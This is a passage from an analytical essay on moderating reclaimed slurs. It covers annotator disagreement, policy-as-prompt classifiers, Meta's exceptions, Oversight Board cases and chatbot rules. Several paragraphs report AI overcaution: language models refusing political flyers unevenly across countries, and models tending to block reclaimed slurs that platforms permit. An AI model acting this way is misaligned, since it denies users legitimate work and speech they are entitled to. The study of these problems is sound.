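That conclusion fits the question about reclamation better than the one about derogation. The average of several judges' answers can be fairly stable even when individuals agree little. If two judges' answers correlate at r, the average of k judges correlates with the average of k similar judges at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Using alpha as an estimate of r, the 0.27 for whether the f-word is derogatory becomes about 0.69 with six judges. Group members share a sense of which posts disparage someone, and a model could learn it from the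 answers of enough members. For the n-word and reclamation, where alpha was slightly negative, averaging more answers wouldn't help.

Another possibility is that each judge is right about a different thing. Whether a post offends a particular trans woman is a fact about her, so neither she nor a friend who reacts differently is wrong. The success of models that use information about the annotator supports this, because nobody could predict a person's answers to new texts if those answers were random. But some of the predictable difference may only reflect how strict each person is. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work in which shifting a classifier's score up or down for each person made it far more accurate. The idea also suits offence better than derogation, because a listener who hears contempt in a greeting the speaker meant kindly has misunderstood the speaker.

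Chance and colleagues' annotators often seem to have imagined different situations for the same post. A post saying that "b-words want a lemonade moment so bad" reminded one of them of Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense. They gave it opposite labels, but might well have agreed if they had known what its author was talking about. On this view, annotators disagree more when posts leave out more context.

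The author's group can't be the only missing context, however. Most theories of reclamation emphasise it, but when annotators were told to assume an in-group author, they agreed no better about reporting than they did about derogation when told to assume nothing. The comparison is rough because the questions differ. Annotators still lacked the tone, the relationship between the speakers and the rest of the conversation.

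Annotators may disagree because they are guessing at missing context or because they have different standards. Researchers can test this by having the same annotators judge the posts again with the full conversation. If they had been guessing, agreement should rise sharply. If agreement stays low but each person repeats their earlier answers, they probably have different standards, and more information about the posts won't reconcile them.

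## Written rules and who sets them

If annotators disagree because they have different standards, a platform can give them all the same one. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, in which annotators record their own views, from prescriptive labelling, in which they apply one stated rule even if they dislike it. Neither is better in itself, but models trained on the two kinds of label learn different things.

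### Recording views and applying a rule

Röttger and colleagues had 60 people label the same 200 tweets from the Davidson collection as hateful or not. They randomly assigned the annotators to three groups of 20 and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and works with any number of annotators.

| What annotators judged | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
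|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they personally felt the post was hateful | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether it met the criteria for hate speech | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Whether it met the criteria for hate speech | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People who received the short definition disagreed about as much as people who gave their own opinions, and on much the same posts. Detailed guidelines made annotators much more consistent, but that was the only improvement. Twenty annotators following a rule against every slur, for example, would all agree to remove a friendly greeting that contains one.

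The experiment also makes the low agreement in IYKYK less surprising. IYKYK's labels are descriptive, and a kappa of about 0.2 may be normal for such labels.

In the last chapter's example, 13 of 20 annotators called "Yo, my n-word, missed you" harmful, and a model could learn that share. Suppose the same 20 people apply a rule that permits friendly uses between members of the group, and they know that both friends are Black. All 20 should label the greeting as permitted, including the 13 who dislike it. A model trained on these labels learns what the rule allows, but not how many people object. Röttger and colleagues complain that the creators of most datasets neither encouraged annotators to give their personal views nor gave them rules detailed enough to override those views. A model trained on such data predicts an unintended mixture of personal opinions and applied rules.

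Prescriptive labels have their own weaknesses. Whoever writes the guidelines can leave out minority views, and guidelines never cover everything. A whistleblower revealed in 2021 that Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators normally record a verdict but not the guideline that led to it, so the label can't be traced back to a rule. The paper proposes recording both, so that a platform that later drops a guideline can find the labels that depended on it.

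### Putting the policy in the prompt

A toxicity classifier has to infer the rule behind its labels from examples, so when the rule changes, developers have to relabel examples and retrain it. With a language model, they can instead put the policy in the prompt, followed by the post, and ask whether the post breaks it. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of this method, one with only the policy and one that adds examples of posts that do and don't break it.

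OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models made for this purpose. Given a policy and a text, they reason in writing about how the policy applies and return a verdict. A developer can revise the policy in minutes. But OpenAI trained the internal tool on which it based these models by rewarding it for matching experts' verdicts, so that tool, at least, learned to apply policies from human judgments. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than these models given a policy.

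In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger model judged only 46.3% of texts correctly under every one of several policies, slightly ahead of GPT-5 at 43.2%. This measure is strict, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with unrelated errors, would get all five right for only 47% of texts. Stronger models have appeared since, so the figures are better evidence of the task's difficulty than of what is possible now.

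The wording of a policy can also matter even when its content stays the same. Palla and colleagues at Spotify gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, differently worded versions of the same policies and had it classify playlist requests. Bullet points and headings gave the best accuracy, and long-winded descriptions gave the worst. A version with altered punctuation and a shortened version were almost equally accurate overall, at 78.9% and 79.0%, but they led to different mistakes. An editor who tidies the punctuation could therefore change which posts are removed without meaning to change the rule. Adding facts and examples to the policies raised accuracy on average, much as detailed guidelines helped Röttger's annotators.

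### One greeting under two policies

Suppose a platform knows that the sender and recipient of "Yo, my n-word, missed you" are Black friends. Policy A bans posts that contain a racial slur, and Policy B bans posts that demean people because of their race.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must decide | Does the post contain a racial slur? | Does the post demean anyone for their race? |
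| Answer for the greeting | Yes | No |
| Verdict | Remove | Keep |
| Verdict if a White stranger sends it as a taunt | Remove | Remove |

A model can remove the greeting under Policy A and keep it under Policy B without contradicting itself. It can interpret the friends correctly both times, because Policy A makes their friendship irrelevant. Anyone who objects to that removal has to object to the policy. A model that removes the greeting under Policy B has misapplied the policy, and a better model or more information about the friends might prevent the mistake.

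Among real policies, LlamaGuard's hate category resembles Policy B, but ShieldGemma's policy is harder to place. It prohibits racial slurs but, as Chance and Chang point out, permits positive references to a protected group. The greeting is positive and contains a racial slur, but it is about one friend rather than Black people as a group. Two careful readers could therefore disagree about whether the policy allows it.

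### Meta's exception and five mistakes

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads defines slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" for people with a protected characteristic such as race or sexual orientation. Meta bans posts that use slurs to describe or negatively target people. It allows people to use a slur about themselves or in an empowering way, or to repeat one to condemn or report it, but it may remove the post if the speaker's intention is unclear.

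So the definition treats the word itself as harmful, while the exception depends on the speaker. When moderators can't work out what a speaker meant, the clause about unclear intentions has them risk removing a friendly post rather than leaving up an attack. Evidence about how people use slurs could not show that this preference is right.

The Oversight Board is an independent body that can overrule Meta's decisions about individual posts. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five posts that Meta removed and then restored after the Board asked about them:

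- A Greek drag queen described their own walk, clothes and behaviour with a Greek equivalent of the f-word.
- A Turkish speaker in Berlin used a Turkish equivalent about themselves.
- An Ecuadorian affectionately called someone "my cholo", a word that people have used to demean Indigenous and mestizo people.
- A White rapper answered a Black rapper's verse by replacing the n-word with a slur for White people.
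- An Indian user told the story of Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century revolutionary whose surname is also a caste slur.

Meta could have avoided these mistakes without a new rule, because it already had a written exception. It also didn't need to know which group each author belonged to, such as whether the Ecuadorian was Indigenous. It restored the posts because speakers referred to themselves, because "cholo" is often endearing in Ecuador, and because the caption about Udaiya Chamar presented him as a historical figure.

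The five cases can't show how often Meta makes such mistakes, because the Board selected them from appeals in which Meta conceded its error. Neither Meta nor the Board said whether software or people had removed the posts. Only one of the five was in English, and the Board has asked Meta since 2024 to publish audits that would let people compare its accuracy across languages. Meta has built a new system for measuring accuracy but hadn't shared any results by the time of the decision. It has partly adopted another recommendation, to let users explain in an appeal that an exception applies. This lets authors supply facts that only they may know, but by then Meta has already removed the post.

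Meta's explanation also went further than its policy. According to Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), the company permits slurs in "a positive context" and when they draw attention to history, though the written exception mentions neither. This seems a sensible reading of the exception's purpose, but a moderator or model that followed the text literally could have removed the Ecuadorian comment again.

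### The chatbot as a speaker

A moderation system judges other people's words, while a chatbot also has to choose its own. In its Model Spec, the public rules for its models, OpenAI (2025) treats avoiding swear words as a guideline that context can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly asked for swearing. Slurs probably fall under other rules. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several, including rules against abuse and against hateful content directed at protected groups, and a rule that models should transform restricted or sensitive text when asked. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies less on rules. In it, Anthropic wrote that it generally prefers cultivating judgment to imposing strict rules, and that users can ask Claude for crude language.

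Quoting and discussing a slur fit fairly easily within such rules. A chatbot that explains why a film's title replaced the n-word isn't using the word against Black people. Since even a quoted slur can offend, the chatbot may as well mask the word when the reader will still understand it. The Oversight Board did much the same when it spelled out its translation of the Greek slur once and then used asterisks.

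A chatbot has less room for caution when it translates. If someone asks what the Greek drag queen said, "gay man" would be polite but inaccurate, because it would remove the defiance. The chatbot also has to choose an English slur with about the same force, which it can't do from a dictionary alone.

It is unclear whose speech the rule covers in fiction. Suppose a novelist wants a scene in which a bigot insults a Black character. The bigot's line attacks a member of a protected group, but the novelist and the chatbot are attacking nobody. If "directed at protected groups" refers to what happens in the story, the chatbot should refuse to write this scene and much other serious fiction about racism. If the phrase refers to what the user is doing, the chatbot can write the scene, but it has to recognise when a user has invented a character only to make the chatbot recite slurs. Hom's idea of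 linguistic ventriloquism describes this kind of user well.

Whether a chatbot can be an in-group speaker depends on the word and on the theory of reclamation. Anyone can now say "queer" in its reclaimed sense, so a chatbot that avoided it would only make conversations about Queer Studies awkward. But on Ritchie's account, the friendly meaning of the n-word contains a "we" that refers to Black people, and a chatbot can't use "we" that way. On Jeshion's account, the camaraderie rests on shared discrimination, which a chatbot hasn't experienced. Bianchi's theory might allow a chatbot to use the word, since it could make it obvious that it is echoing bigots in order to reject them. But an assistant that imitates whatever style its user prefers gives weak evidence that it rejects bigotry.

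A Black user might still tell a chatbot to greet them with the word, much as Kennedy's White friend gets permission from a Black friend. That permission could settle whether the user has reason to take offence, but it wouldn't make the chatbot a member of the group, and the company can't tell whether the user is Black. Since the chatbot can greet the user just as warmly without the word, the user loses little if it refuses. A user writing a novel loses more if the chatbot refuses to write the same greeting between two Black characters, because the words would belong to the characters.

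Users have reported more swearing than they expected. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, published in August 2026, Graham Barlow says ChatGPT used a form of "fuck" during a conversation about an animated series. Several colleagues and posters in two Reddit threads had noticed the same habit. Barlow considered the swearing unprompted, but he had written "God damn" earlier in the conversation, which a model that treats casual language as permission to swear could have taken as a cue. These few anecdotes can't show how common the habit was, and none of them involved slurs.

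There seems to be no count of how often chatbots refuse to quote or translate slurs. The nearest evidence is about politics. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), researchers asked models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising governments. The models refused more often for some countries than for others, so a chatbot's refusals can vary in ways its users wouldn't expect from a general rule. It would take similar tests to find out whether refusals also vary between reclaimed slurs from different communities.

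### Who writes the rules

The owner of a platform can change its standard quickly. In January 2025, Meta rewrote its hateful conduct policy. An older version listed "I hate" and "I can't stand" as banned expressions when they target a protected group, but the current list omits them. The meaning of these expressions hasn't changed, but a classifier trained on the older labels would still remove them. Meta's Oversight Board complained that the company had announced the changes "hastily" and had not disclosed what human rights checks, if any, it had done, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*.

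Companies that build models also influence the rules. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that a platform's policy is only one layer of a model's instructions. The developer's instructions rank above it, so a model could still tend to block reclaimed slurs that the platform permits. Developers also supply ready-made policies. OpenAI released safety policies written as prompts in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), and a platform that copies one adopts OpenAI's standard. Chance and Chang found such large differences between systems that they think what happens to a post with a reclaimed slur depends more on which vendor the platform uses than on any stated policy.

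Neumann and colleagues worry most about communities that govern themselves. Volunteer moderators argue over hard cases, hear appeals and revise their rules as the community's language changes. If a model takes over this work, the volunteers lose practice and may start rewording their rules to suit the model. Palla and colleagues worry that large platforms may prefer simple rules because models apply them consistently. They compare this to American television in the 1950s and 1960s, when a shared code made local stations' programmes more alike. For slurs, the simple rule is to ban the word, which would suit outsiders better than the groups that have reclaimed it. Both papers argue that such effects could occur but don't measure them, and a model that handled exceptions well would weaken the incentive to simplify rules.

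These questions are becoming more urgent. In June, MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported that Meta planned to send more of its human reviewers' work to language models by the end of the year. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board worries that models will in effect decide what people may say, and it calls for regular audits and independent oversight. In October, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research meant to produce guidance for the whole industry.

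### Must people always supply the standard?

People can give a model a standard of harm from outside either by writing a policy or by choosing whose judgments it learns from. The argument that they will always have to do one or the other starts from the fact that text contains many standards. A model trained to predict text can write convincingly both for people who welcome the reclaimed f-word and for people who want it gone, but it has to favour one side when it decides whether to keep or remove a post. If Talat and colleagues are right that a common verdict isn't necessarily correct, counting the writers on each side won't settle which to favour.

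One objection is that people learn when words insult without reading a policy. Children try an insult on a friend and learn from the reaction whether they have gone too far. But those reactions come from particular people, and a child in another neighbourhood would learn different limits. The child's surroundings determine whose judgments count, even though nobody planned it. Developers make that choice deliberately when they recruit annotators.

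The objector can reply that this makes the original claim trivial. If growing up somewhere counts as receiving a standard from outside, every learner needs one, and the claim applies to language models only as it applies to everyone else. The important question is whether developers have to choose the standard themselves. They may not have to if a model can work out which community it is in and follow its customs, as a newcomer to a forum does by reading old discussions.

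A model could probably follow local customs quite well in a forum where they are settled. But someone has to choose that standard, and it is not always a good one. In a white supremacist forum, it would protect hostile slurs. On an open feed, one post can reach Black readers who use the n-word with friends and others who, like Asim, think nobody should, so there is no shared custom to follow.

Another objection is that written rules can't replace learned judgment, because someone has to apply them. Meta's exception requires a clear intention, and any definition of "clear" would also need interpreting. A co-chair of the Oversight Board told the Washington Examiner that no rule could capture all the ways people use the same word. A list of slurs also can't include a word that nobody has used as a slur yet. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that monitors online antisemitism, describes an Instagram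 video celebrating the Holocaust in which a juice box emoji stood for Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A model that had learned how such codes work might recognise a new one before anyone updated the policy.

Defenders of outside standards can accept all of this. A moderator can use judgment to decide whether a post demeans someone, but not whether the platform should ban demeaning posts or every post with a slur. A moderator with excellent judgment could apply Policy A or Policy B. Rules also produce agreement that shared experience doesn't, since Röttger's annotators agreed with each other far more when they had detailed guidelines.

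Choosing a standard and applying it aren't always separate. When Meta decided that a positive context was enough, it both applied its exception and widened it. A model that applies a vague policy to millions of posts makes many small decisions of this kind, which no one may have approved. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for a mistake. That may be impractical for every post on a large platform, but people could still hear appeals and check samples of doubtful cases.

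Their further claim that AI "can only look backward" seems too strong. A moderator can describe a word's new use in the prompt, and a capable model can apply that description immediately. However, someone still has to notice the change, or the model needs access to recent conversations from which it could detect the change itself.

"Always" also goes too far in some cases. Practically everyone agrees about explicit death threats, so a model can learn the shared standard and nobody has to pick a side. A platform that lets readers set their own filters doesn't need a single verdict on the reclaimed f-word, although each reader then supplies a standard. A model without any policy will still return a verdict when asked, so models can evidently choose in some sense. The argument from conflicting texts supports a narrower claim about authority. When people disagree about a slur and one decision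 will bind them all, they have reason to want a decision-maker they can question and overrule, however well the model understands the word.
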